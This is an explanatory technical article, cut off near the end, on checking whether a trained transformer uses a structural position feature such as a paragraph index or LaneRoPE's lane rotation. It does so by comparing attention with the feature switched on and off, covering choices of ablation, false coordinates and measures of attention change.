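# Testing whether a transformer uses a structural position feature by comparing attention with the feature on and off

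## What the test asks, and why a better benchmark score does not answer it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or small patches of an image. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information between tokens, and for this the network needs some representation of each token's position. Many designs supply only the token's place in reading order, but some also supply the paragraph it belongs to, the parallel sequence it is part of, or its row in an image. Such an addition is called a structural position feature, and the number it assigns to a token, such as a paragraph index, is the token's structural coordinate.

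Designers add the feature with a use in mind, but training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, which does not guarantee that the network will use the feature as intended. One direct check is to switch the feature off in the trained weights, run the same input again and compare the attention in the two runs. This is called an in-place ablation because the network gets no further training. A retrained ablation instead involves training a second network without the feature and comparing the two networks, usually by benchmark score. That comparison measures whether having the feature during training led to a better model, but does not show what the trained network does with it. Without a second network for comparison, a better benchmark score does not even show that the feature contributed to the gain.

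### From scores to attention weights

The transformer and its form of attention come from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer computes three vectors for every token by multiplying the token's current vector with three learned matrices. The query of token i and the key of token j together decide how much i reads from j, and the value of token j is what i reads. The calculation starts with an attention score:

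score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. If those entries are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division the scores would grow with the size of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_l exp(score(i, l))

The attention weights for token i are positive and sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Most language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

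Because the weights must sum to 1, changing one weight always changes at least one other. Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens it can read. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change to the network lowers only the first score, to 0, the weights become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second and third weights have risen even though their scores did not change. Adding the same constant to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged.

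A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with 64 entries in each query and key. A head's attention pattern is its table of weights for one input, which researchers usually draw as a heat map, or attention map. The layer combines its heads' outputs and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

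### Two ways to supply position

The score formula does not refer to position, so without a mask, a transformer that receives only the tokens cannot distinguish one ordering from another. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. If a layer's input carries no order information, its scores depend only on pairs of token vectors, so its output carries none either, and the same holds for the layer above. A causal mask changes this because the first token can attend to only one token, while the hundredth can attend to a hundred. Most masked models also have an explicit position signal, but *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out this effect of the mask and notes that it calls into question whether they need one.

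The original transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector once, before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, and found that learned position vectors gave nearly identical results. If x is the token's vector and p its position vector, queries, keys and values are all computed from x + p. The product of a query and a key therefore expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Because position is part of the residual stream from the start, it is available to every later layer.

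Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, leaves the token vectors alone. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take one such plane with a turning rate of θ radians per token. If φ is the angle between query and key before any turning, that plane contributes to the score of token i for token j, up to the usual scaling,

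|q| |k| cos(φ + (j − i) θ)

With RoPE, the positions of a query and a key affect their attention score only through the difference between those positions. A query at position 7 and a key at position 5 give the same score as the same two vectors at positions 107 and 105. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so RoPE affects the score only through the angle between the query and the key in each plane. In the standard setting, the fastest plane turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that, as *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes.

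RoPE rotates queries and keys in every layer but leaves the values unchanged, so position can enter the residual stream only indirectly, by changing which values a token reads and how much weight each one gets. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts image models that add a learned vector once, before the first layer, with those that rotate at every layer. This difference matters for an on/off comparison because an added vector enters at one point, while a rotation acts in every head of every layer.

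### Three structural position features

A structural position feature can use the same method with a different number. The reason to use one for text is that reading order does not determine structure. Xiang (2026) points out in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* that a text of n tokens can be divided into paragraphs in 2^(n−1) ways without changing the token order. Xiang's design gives each token a paragraph index, a sentence index within the paragraph and a token index within the sentence, so a token labelled (2, 1, 6) is the sixth token in the first sentence of the second paragraph. Each index sets the rotation for a separate share of the query and key entries.

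Parallel sequences raise a similar problem. In *LaneRoPE* (Cesa, Hehn and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes several solutions to one problem at the same time, called lanes, and tokens in each lane can attend to what the others contain so far. Tokens written at the same step have the same position number, so ordinary RoPE does not distinguish between lanes. LaneRoPE adds a second rotation, by an angle proportional to the lane's index.

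Image models cut a picture into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. In the rotary models that Mannes and colleagues studied, half of the planes in each head rotate according to the patch's row and half according to its column. The models receive no other position information, such as a separate signal for reading order, so switching off both row and column leaves them with none. By contrast, a text model that loses its paragraph index still has the order of the words within each sentence.

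In all three designs, two tokens with the same coordinate undergo the same rotation, so it cancels from their score. A paragraph rotation therefore directly changes only the scores between tokens in different paragraphs. The weights within a paragraph change only because softmax makes each token's weights sum to 1.

### Three claims about a feature

Three claims about such a feature are easy to run together:

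- the feature changes attention, so that the weights differ when it is off;
- the network responds to the coordinate's content, so that true paragraph numbers have an effect that arbitrary numbers lack;
- the network uses the coordinate for its intended purpose, for instance to keep apart two paragraphs that discuss different people.

A change in attention is the easiest of these to demonstrate and the least informative. Rotating queries and keys changes attention scores almost by definition, and a network trained with meaningless numbers in a channel will still adapt its weights to that channel in some way. Xiang found that even random paragraph labels changed attention. So two attention heat maps can differ even if the network has learned nothing about paragraphs.

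Evidence that a position feature's content matters does not show what the model uses it for. Ordinary RoPE is the best-documented example. Su and colleagues justified it partly by arguing that attention would decay as tokens get further apart. Barbero and colleagues showed that this decay depends on assuming that queries and keys are constant vectors pointing the same way. If queries and keys are drawn at random, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that puts the largest attention weight at exactly that distance. In Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, they found that queries and keys are largest, on average, in the slowest-rotating planes, which they suspect carry information about meaning. The fastest planes matter mostly in a few heads with rigid patterns, such as one in which each token attends to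 the token just before it. Gemma clearly uses the position number, but the way it does so doesn't look much like the decay that Su and colleagues used to justify RoPE.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information, such as a patch's row, from a network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it, as Mannes and colleagues stress in their review of earlier work on image models. They add that proposed fixes for weak spatial reasoning in such models have changed the position encoding and been "judged only by benchmark scores".

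### What the LaneRoPE scores leave open

LaneRoPE's evaluation shows how little a benchmark score can settle, because it includes a condition in which the structural feature has no effect. With a single sequence, all tokens have the same sequence index, so the extra rotation cancels from every attention score. Cesa and colleagues state that the method then reduces to standard RoPE. LaneRoPE also has a bias that favours attention within a token's own sequence, but with one sequence it adds the same constant to all of that token's scores, which does not change the softmax output.

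Cesa and colleagues tested two open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Every model generated four solutions per problem and was scored on the majority answer. The solutions are independent when the model generates one sequence at a time, but when it generates four together, it can attend to the other three while writing each one. Some models received preference training, which raises the likelihood of correct solutions and lowers that of wrong ones. Others received supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of simulated collaborations. Cesa and colleagues also used the same preference data to train their own implementation of Bridge, a rival design that passes information between sequences through additional attention layers.

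| Model and training | Base model | One sequence | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LaneRoPE, preference training | 52.1 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| 7B, LaneRoPE, supervised | 52.1 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| 7B, Bridge, preference training | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| 1.5B, LaneRoPE, preference training | 43.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 51.3 |

The 7B model with preference training gains 12.0 points over its base with four sequences, but it already gains 10.9 with one sequence, when the sequence rotation can do nothing. The smaller model gets slightly worse as sequences are added. Cesa and colleagues also compared eight versions of the 7B model on the three hardest problem sets, varying how they initialised the rotation, whether training could adjust its frequencies, and which kind of fine-tuning followed. With one sequence, all eight beat the base model by 4.6 to 13.1 points. Going from one sequence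 to four changed their scores by between -3.0 and +4.0 points. The paper gives no error bars for these averages, so it is hard to say how much of that spread is noise.

The most obvious explanation for the 10.9-point gain is the fine-tuning itself. For the preference training, Cesa and colleagues had each base model write eight solutions to each of 40,315 mathematics questions, kept the questions on which at most half the solutions were right, and arranged the results into about 15,000 groups of two to four. Training a model on its own right and wrong answers should help with or without a new rotation. Training and test solutions also had the same limit of 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish within that limit.

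The rotation in LaneRoPE was present throughout fine-tuning, and it may have shaped the weights in a way that still helps when only one sequence runs. There is some precedent for a position signal that helps mainly during training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) found that position embeddings considerably speed up the initial training of language models, and that models can do without them after a short recalibration. Separating this effect from that of fine-tuning alone would require a model with the same fine-tuning and no cross-sequence feature, which Cesa and colleagues do not report. Bridge, the closest comparison, also shows most of its gain with one sequence, but its extra layers stay in the network in that condition, so it is not a clean baseline.

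Going from four sequences to one removes the other sequences as well as the rotation, so the 1.1 points between 63.0 and 64.1 mix the benefit of having more text to read with the benefit of knowing which sequence the text came from. The supervised models have the same problem. Scored on single solutions without a vote, they average 42.6 with one sequence, the same as the base model, and 44.7 with two. This looks like a real effect of reading across sequences, and it is the most favourable comparison for the design. But Cesa and colleagues caution that single-solution scores favour linked sequences, because each answer is generated with access to the others. Even a real effect of reading across sequences would not show that the rotation produced it. The informative comparison would keep all four sequences, their text and the permission to read across them, and neutralise only the rotation.

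A benchmark score can also stay stable when a feature badly disrupts the model's output. Cesa and colleagues added LaneRoPE to the 7B model without any fine-tuning and ran two sequences. The majority-vote average barely changed, from 52.1 for the base model to 52.5, while accuracy on single solutions fell from 42.6 to 25.5. Many of the solutions were corrupted and contained no final answer in the required format, so they didn't count in the vote.

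None of this counts against LaneRoPE as engineering. For somebody choosing a model, 64.1 against 52.1 may be all that matters.

### Attention maps as illustration

*LaneRoPE* includes a figure showing attention at several strengths of the bias towards a token's own sequence. The starting point is a scheme called GroupThink, which places the sequences at widely separated stretches of one long position line. Increasing the bias suppresses reading between sequences and brings the model closer to independent sampling, so the figure shows that the bias works as designed. However, only the bias varies, while the sequence rotation stays on throughout, and the figure shows the model at initialisation, before fine-tuning. Testing whether the fine-tuned network relies on the sequence index would require using the fine-tuned weights and changing the rotation.

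Researchers have long shown attention maps in support of a design. Vaswani and colleagues printed examples from their first transformer and remarked that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) relied on maps more heavily in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*. Their network, an LSTM (an older recurrent architecture) with attention, turned commands such as "jump twice after look" into sequences of actions. It kept two representations of each word, one to decide where to attend and one to supply the content. To check that the method "works in the expected way", they plotted the maps for one example from each of two tasks and saw the weight fall on the right input words. They also ran ablations, retraining the network with parts removed, and accuracy on one task dropped from 98.8 to 63.4 per cent with a single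 representation. But they reported only accuracy for those variants, so a reader cannot check whether the weaker networks produced different maps, which is necessary before crediting the maps to the design.

The early method closest to the features discussed here is the segment attention of Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Positional Encoding for Transformers*. When an input consists of two texts, such as a question and a passage, their model adds a learned number to the attention score for each combination of segments, separately in every head. Moving the segment signal from the input into the heads raised one version's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 84.9 to 85.2. As evidence of the mechanism, they plotted "representative patterns" for an input of 32 tokens with the second segment starting at index 16, and observed that the model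 could now attend more to particular segments. The plots leave out the part of the score that comes from the tokens themselves and show only the contribution of position and segment. Blocks are visible because the segment term is constant within each one. On real text the score also includes the token term, and if that is much larger than the segment term, the blocks may hardly affect the attention weights. Comparing the full model's attention on the same text with the segment numbers intact and with them set to zero would have measured their effect.

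## Deciding what "off" means in trained weights

An on/off comparison starts with a prediction, written down before anyone looks at the attention maps. The prediction needs to give a direction of change for particular tokens, because almost any edit will move some attention weights, and a prediction that "attention will change" would almost always come true. For a paragraph index, the prediction might be that turning the index off will make tokens just after a paragraph break put more weight on the previous paragraph and less on their own, relative to pairs of tokens equally far apart within one paragraph.

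The experimenter should also name the heads in the prediction, or at least give a rule for choosing them. The models in Xiang's paragraph experiments have 8 layers of 8 heads, and among 64 heads a few will probably show almost any pattern by chance. If nobody knows in advance which heads matter, the experimenter can choose them using one batch of texts and test them on another.

If the attention weights barely change, or change just as much when one set of arbitrary paragraph numbers replaces another, then those heads are probably not using paragraph structure in the predicted way. The test needs a numerical threshold for what counts as "barely". Mannes and colleagues set a threshold when they tried to edit position in rotary image models through a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents an internal vector as a short list of active features. They decided beforehand that a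 usable edit must lower their measure of spatial structure by at least 30 per cent. In one model, zeroing 22 features, the most they tried, lowered it from 0.948 to 0.863, or about 9 per cent. Partly for that reason, they edited the rotations directly instead.

### Deleting or replacing an added vector

Some features add a vector to each token before the first layer. Deleting that vector to switch the feature off amounts to setting it to zero, a value that may never have occurred in training. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation must write something in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value and lists the alternatives: the average over many inputs, the value from a different input, or whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions.

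The mean is the most common of these replacements. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how substituting the mean differs from zeroing for the outputs of attention heads, and the same reasoning applies to position vectors. Each output or vector is a mean plus a variation around it. Zeroing removes both, while substituting the mean removes only the variation, which is the part that can distinguish one paragraph from another.

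What the mean leaves behind is visible in the attention score. Write x_i for the vector of token i, p̄ for the average position vector and M for the combined query and key matrices. Leaving aside scaling and normalisation, the score of token i for token j in the first layer becomes

(x_i + p̄)ᵀ M (x_j + p̄) = x_iᵀ M x_j + x_iᵀ M p̄ + p̄ᵀ M x_j + p̄ᵀ M p̄

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so softmax cancels them. The third term remains as a fixed preference for attending to certain kinds of token, such as punctuation, and carries no information about position. Deleting the vector removes this preference too, so attention can change for reasons unrelated to structure. Giving every token the vector for paragraph 1 works much like using the mean, except that the fixed preference now comes from paragraph 1's vector, so the result may depend on which paragraph the experimenter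 picked.

Mannes and colleagues tried two versions of "off" on image classifiers that add a learned vector to each patch: deleting the vectors and shuffling them among the patches. The four models below share an architecture but were trained differently. The figures are the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Model | Intact | Vectors deleted | Vectors shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.2 | 24.9 | 28.5 |
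| AugReg | 78.6 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| SAM | 81.0 | 40.0 | 23.1 |
| DeiT-III | 84.6 | 23.5 | 32.1 |

Deletion hurts DeiT-III almost 9 points more than shuffling does, but it hurts SAM 17 points less. The two edits also remove different information. After shuffling, a probe could still identify a patch's exact place almost perfectly, because each place still had its own vector. But neighbouring places no longer had similar vectors, so the grid's layout was lost.

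A finer edit on the supervised model gives some idea of how much damage comes from deletion itself. Mannes and colleagues found 20 features in its third layer that respond to particular rows or columns. Zeroing them cut accuracy from 81.2 to 61.5, and replacing them with their means cut it to 62.8, so the choice between the two hardly mattered here. Zeroing other features that were equally active but carried no position information cut accuracy to 76.6. Roughly 4.6 of the 19.7 points lost might therefore be expected from removing any features that active. Copying in the position features from the same patch of a different image barely changed accuracy (80.8), but copying them from a different patch of the same image lowered it to 56.0, so wrong position information did more harm than removing it.

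Zeroing can also make a network appear to work better than it does. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a test that keeps only a small set of components and replaces the rest. The model kept its original prediction in 33 per cent of cases when the replacements were zeros, and in 3 per cent when they came from other inputs. The paper's proposed explanation is that much of what a model's components output counts against the token it finally predicts, and zeroing removes those contributions too.

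### Rotations: the identity and the constant coordinate

Rotations have a more natural off state: the identity, a rotation by zero degrees. It leaves the queries and keys as the network computed them. Zeroing the rotated entries would be a larger change, because it would also delete whatever content the query and key match on in those planes.

Another option is to leave the rotation running and give every token the same coordinate. Suppose token i is in paragraph a, token j is in paragraph b, and one plane turns by ω radians per paragraph. With φ again the angle between query and key before any turning, that plane contributes

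|q| |k| cos(φ + (b − a) ω)

to the score. The identity reduces this to |q| |k| cos φ. If every token has paragraph number c, then b − a = c − c = 0 and the result is again |q| |k| cos φ. It makes no difference whether c is 0 or 700. The equality holds in every head and layer. For a design like Xiang's, where the paragraph index has its own planes, the constant coordinate and the identity are therefore the same experiment.

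Image models can be an exception because they often include extra tokens that don't represent a patch. In the models that Mannes and colleagues studied, these tokens receive no rotation, so a constant of 7 would rotate every patch relative to them. Only a constant of 0 matches the identity there. The same care applies to any token outside the structure.

The algebra also provides a check on the code. Both runs have identical inputs to the first layer, so that layer's scores between tokens of the same paragraph must be the same in both, and any difference means the edit has a bug.

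The two methods part ways when structure and token order share the same planes. In LaneRoPE, Cesa and colleagues add the two angles together. For a token at step i of sequence m reading from step j of sequence n, a plane contributes

|q| |k| cos(φ + (j − i) θ + (n − m) ω)

where θ is the turn per token and ω is now the turn per sequence. A constant sequence index removes the last term and keeps token order. Replacing the whole rotation with the identity removes both. To put numbers on it, let θ be 0.1, ω be 0.8 and φ be 0, with vectors of length 1, and consider a token at step 10 of sequence 2:

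| Token it reads from | Feature on | Constant sequence index | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7, sequence 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Step 1, sequence 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Step 7, sequence 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Setting the index to a constant isolates structure here because it changes only the score between sequences. Using the identity instead changes every score and makes near and distant tokens look alike, so a difference in attention could come entirely from lost token order.

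Even a constant index is not neutral in LaneRoPE, because it changes the distances between tokens in different sequences. In LaneRoPE's simplest starting settings, one step between sequences equals 8,192 steps along a sequence. When a token at step 50 of sequence 1 reads step 48 of sequence 0, the rotation therefore corresponds to a distance of 8,194 positions. With a constant index, it corresponds to a distance of 2. A head that normally reads from the previous token would then have a candidate in every sequence.

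LaneRoPE's bias towards a token's own sequence also depends on n − m, so a constant index cancels the bias as well as the rotation. Cesa and colleagues start training with a very strong bias, and removing it could easily swamp the effect of removing the rotation. An experimenter can test the rotation alone by using the constant index for the rotation and the true index for the bias.

### False coordinates

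A substitution control keeps the feature on but gives it wrong content. Xiang tested trained networks with the true paragraph index, a constant, and two substitutes that have paragraph breaks about as often as the real text but not in the same places. One substitute assigns random labels. The other starts a new paragraph every 132 tokens for Wikipedia articles, every 102 for Python code and every 64 for web pages.

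In Xiang's design, the sentence index restarts in each paragraph and the token index restarts in each sentence, so only the paragraph index separates a token at (2, 1, 6) from one at (5, 1, 6). Setting the paragraph index to a constant gives both tokens the same coordinates. This removes paragraph membership and most long-range reading order at once, which may be part of why the constant did the most damage of the four in every corpus. Grid numbers rise steadily through the text, so they still separate early tokens from late ones. Comparing the true index with the grid is therefore the cleaner test of whether the network uses the actual paragraph breaks.

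None of these substitutes fully removes paragraph information, because they all leave the sentence index unchanged, and it still restarts at each real paragraph break. Within a paragraph, a token can only look back to its own sentence or to lower-numbered ones. If a token in sentence 1 attends to one in sentence 4, there must be a break between them, regardless of their paragraph indices. The false indices also create combinations that never occurred in training, such as a sentence index that restarts halfway through a stretch of text labeled as one paragraph.

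Changing a single paragraph break is a smaller disturbance. Xiang gave two real neighbouring paragraphs the same number, or gave part of one paragraph a new number, and left the tokens, their order and the other indices unchanged. In a model with a causal mask, attention must stay exactly the same for every token before the edit, which provides another check on the code. Whether or not the experimenter renumbers the later paragraphs after a merge, some distances change between paragraphs that were not merged, so the comparison should focus on pairs of tokens on either side of the edited break.

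### Switching off one head, layer or axis

A rotation acts separately in every head of every layer, so an experimenter can remove it from only part of the network. In their rotary image models, Mannes and colleagues could set the rotations in the row planes to the identity while keeping those in the column planes, and could do this in just one head or a range of layers. An added vector can't be removed selectively in this way after the first layer because it is already mixed into the residual stream, so they needed a sparse autoencoder to find traces of it.

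A partial edit tests where the network uses the coordinate. If the edit has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the network does not use the coordinate at all. Other heads may supply the same information, an edit in a late layer leaves in place whatever earlier layers have already written, and later layers can partly rebuild position after an experimenter removes early rotations.

The choice of what to measure matters just as much. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) masks ordinary RoPE in a trained language model with 380 million parameters by setting the rotations for two neighbouring groups of frequencies at a time to the identity. The most damaging mask lowered the average on six retrieval tasks, which require finding information in a text, from 27.72 to 21.57 per cent, but changed commonsense accuracy by only 0.03 points. Someone who ran only the commonsense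 tests would have concluded that the model did not use these rotations. The effect also varied among the retrieval tasks, with three losing more than 5 points each and the other three less than 2.

### In-place and retrained ablation

All the edits so far are in-place ablations. Their main advantage is that they test the actual network under study, but they may push it into states that did not occur in training, and then the damage overstates how much the network used the feature. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. *Thinking Sparks!*, which deliberately zeroes heads, treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on those heads under complete removal.

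The risk is probably smaller for a structural coordinate than for reading order. Under ordinary RoPE, a token is at distance zero only from itself, so the identity rotation puts every pair of different tokens in an unfamiliar relation. Paragraph distance zero is already familiar, because any two tokens in the same paragraph have it, but a long document in which every pair of tokens is at distance zero is not.

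Mannes and colleagues tested the risk in rotary image classifiers by giving patches the rotations of other, randomly chosen positions. One intact model had an accuracy of 84.6 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 38.8 per cent when the identity replaced every rotation, and to 34.2 and 33.4 per cent with two different shuffles. Two other models showed the same order. If most of the damage came from unrotated vectors being unfamiliar, shuffling familiar rotations should have reduced accuracy less than the identity did, but it reduced accuracy slightly more. This is good evidence against that explanation but not conclusive, because shuffled rotations give misleading position information, which may do a different kind of harm.

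Retraining avoids the problem because the second network never learns to rely on the feature. But it tests something different, as a small example shows. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained networks on a puzzle with six names. Each input gives two names and then repeats one of them, and the network must produce the other, so the answer to "John Mary John" is Mary. A network with one layer, two heads and added position vectors solved all 60 possible inputs. One head read from the first two names. When Adhikari gave every name the same averaged vector in the trained network, that head's attention map looked the same, so the head was using position.

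Adhikari then trained the same architecture from scratch without position vectors. It reached about 70 per cent accuracy, and in its averaged attention maps both heads put the most weight on the correct name. So a network can get well above chance on the puzzle without position vectors. This does not show what the original network would do without them, because the second network never developed the positional head. Adhikari does not report the direct test, which would be to replace the original network's position vectors with their mean.

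The averaged maps can also make a head appear to find the unrepeated name when it cannot detect repetition. The last token of every input is the same marker, so without position vectors its query never varies. With only one layer, each name's key depends only on the name. A head can therefore prefer some names to others, but it cannot favour a name for appearing only once. Suppose a head gives name A nine times the weight of name B, and ignore the weight on markers. If A appears once and B twice, A gets 0.82 and each B gets 0.09. If B appears once and A twice, B gets 0.05 and each A gets 0.47. Averaged over the two inputs, the unrepeated name gets 0.44 and each repeated token gets 0.28. Any unequal preference between two names gives the unrepeated name the higher average. The network's 70 per cent accuracy must come from how the heads' outputs combine, perhaps because a repeated name contributes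 twice.

In larger models, retraining without a feature doesn't separate how much the feature helps learning from how much the finished network uses it. Gelberg and colleagues trained language models with 494 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens and removed RoPE at different points. Final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.72 with RoPE throughout, 23.77 without it from the start, and 22.42 when it was removed halfway through. When they removed RoPE after about 14 billion tokens and trained on for the last 2 billion, final perplexity was 21.73. The comparison from scratch suggests that the model needs RoPE, but the late removal suggests that such a model can do without it if it had RoPE for most of its training.

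*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained from scratch. Rotating as little as 10 per cent of the query and key entries could match full RoPE, while rotating none slowed training and could cause sudden jumps in the loss. These results don't show that an existing model with full RoPE doesn't use the rotation of the other 90 per cent.

Gelberg and colleagues do not report an in-place ablation, which would give the perplexity immediately after removing the rotations, before any further training. That perplexity must have been worse than the ones they report, because they describe a recovery. A pretrained model with 360 million parameters regained over 95 per cent of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens, or 0.8 per cent of its original training. Recovery does not mean that the rotations were unused before. In the 494-million-parameter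 experiment, the further training used a peak learning rate more than three times that of the original run, so the weights could have changed substantially. For an attention comparison, the "off" run should come before any such training, because afterwards the two attention maps would come from networks with different weights.

Another option is to retrain the model with the channel kept but without its true content. Xiang trained a version of the paragraph model with random labels, redrawn at every training step so that the network could not memorise them for a document. This version is the same size as the real one and was otherwise trained the same way, so comparing the two shows what true paragraph numbers add beyond having the extra channel. Deleting the channel could not show this, because it removes both at once.

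| Question | Kind of "off" |
|---|---|
| Does this network's attention depend on the coordinate? | Constant coordinate everywhere; the identity is equivalent if structure has its own planes |
| Does it depend on structure, when structure and token order share planes? | Constant coordinate only |
| Does it respond to the true breaks, or to any numbers? | Random or evenly spaced coordinates |
| Does one particular break matter? | Merge or split at that break |
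| Does it use the differences between added vectors? | Replace each vector with the mean |
| Which heads, layers or axes act on the coordinate? | Identity in that part alone |
| Can this network learn to do without the feature? | Remove it and train briefly |
| Does the task need the feature? | Retrain without it, allowing for slower learning |
| Do true coordinates help beyond the extra channel? | Retrain with random coordinates |

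## Recording and comparing the two sets of attention patterns

With "off" defined, the comparison itself goes in this order:

1. Choose the texts and fix their tokens.
2. Run the network with the feature on and again with it off, storing the attention scores and weights of every head.
3. Sort the token pairs by structural relation (same paragraph, neighbouring paragraph and so on) and by distance.
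4. Compare pairs that differ in structural relation but are equally far apart.
5. Repeat over many texts and over several networks trained from different random seeds.

If the model generates a new continuation in each run, the attention patterns come from different inputs once the two texts differ. It is better to let the model write once, with the feature on, and use that text as the input to both runs. For LaneRoPE, this would mean replaying the four solutions with every token at its original step.

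The experimenter needs to record both scores and weights because softmax can change a weight even when its score stays the same. A model like Xiang's, which has 64 heads and reads 1,024 tokens at a time, produces about 34 million pairs per text in each run. Storing them all takes a lot of space, so it is practical to add up group totals during the run and keep the full tables for only a few texts. Many fast attention routines never write out the weights. With those, the experimenter has to switch to a slower routine and should check that it gives the same outputs.

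Those 34 million pairs still come from one text, and pairs from the same text resemble each other, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole documents. Xiang resampled documents with replacement 4,000 times and recalculated the effect of an edit each time. To compare two models, Xiang used 2,000 resamples and gave both models the same documents in each, so that differences between documents largely cancelled. An on/off comparison can be paired the same way.

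Such an interval accounts for variation between texts but not between training runs. Xiang trained three networks per condition, and even when all three show an effect in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. Six out of six would give 0.03. The random seed can make a large difference. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of several model sizes and found that some small models never learned a simple repetition task that others of the same size learned.

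Heads with the same layer and number also have no special relation across seeds, so it makes more sense to compare, say, the most affected head in each network than the third head of layer 2 in each. Even within one network, the important heads can change with the text. Baherwani and colleagues ranked the heads of 410-million-parameter models by how much copying each head's attention pattern into an earlier checkpoint helped with the repetition task. The top 16 heads for two samples had 10 in common in one network but only 2 in another.

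### Four keys and a paragraph boundary

Suppose a query can attend to four keys, each with a score of 4 before any paragraph rotation. Two of the keys are in the query's own paragraph, and the other two are across a boundary that rotates them by 60 degrees relative to the query. For simplicity, assume that the whole score comes from planes that the paragraph index rotates, and that query and key point the same way before rotation. The scores across the boundary then fall to 4 × cos 60° = 2.

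| | Score, each key in own paragraph | Score, each key across | Weight, each key in own paragraph | Weight, each key across | Total weight across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Feature off | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The total weight across the boundary, W, is the easiest number to interpret. Here it is 0.12 with the feature on and 0.50 with it off. Three other measures compare the two runs directly:

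total variation distance = ½ Σ_j |weight_on(j) − weight_off(j)|

log ratio = ln(W_on / W_off)

change in log-odds = ln(W_on / (1 − W_on)) − ln(W_off / (1 − W_off))

The total variation distance is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other, about 0.38 here. The log ratio is about −1.43. The log-odds change by exactly −2, the same as the change in score, because the scores of both keys across the boundary changed by the same amount.

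These measures can give very different impressions of the same rotation. Keep the two keys in the query's paragraph but put 200 keys across the boundary instead of two, all with the same scores as before:

| Measure | Two keys across | 200 keys across |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight across, on | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Total weight across, off | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Total variation distance | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Log ratio | −1.43 | −0.06 |
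| Change in log-odds | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The rotation affects each key the same way in both columns, but in the second column most of the weight stays across the boundary because so many keys are there. The same thing will happen in any comparison between a corpus of short paragraphs and one of long paragraphs.

The logarithmic measures have the opposite weakness, because they exaggerate changes in very small weights. If the weight across falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the log ratio is −2.3, larger in magnitude than in the example, though less than a thousandth of the attention has moved. Raw score differences do not depend on the weights, so they can be large for a key that receives almost no attention in either run.

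Total variation distance doesn't show which way attention moved, so it would also be 0.38 if the feature had drawn attention towards the other paragraph and away from the query's own. Almost any edit gives a positive value because the distance can't be negative, so it should be compared with a baseline, such as the distance between two runs with different random paragraph numbers. The distance should be calculated for each query and then averaged, because if a head shifts towards the boundary in half the texts and away from it in the other half, the averaged patterns with the feature on and off may be identical.

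Some researchers also report entropy, −Σ_j weight(j) ln weight(j), which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. In the four-key example, it is 1.06 with the feature on and 1.39 with it off. A change in entropy shows whether a pattern became sharper but not which tokens gained attention, so it is a poor test of a prediction about paragraphs.

A reasonable minimum is to report the signed change in total attention weight across the boundary, the changes in attention scores that produced it, and the total variation distance between the two patterns, which can reveal changes nobody predicted.

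### Direct and downstream effects

When the feature is turned off in every layer, the attention pattern of a head in the sixth layer changes for two reasons. The direct effect is that the head's own queries and keys no longer get the paragraph rotation. The downstream effect is that its inputs change, because the five layers below also ran without the rotation.

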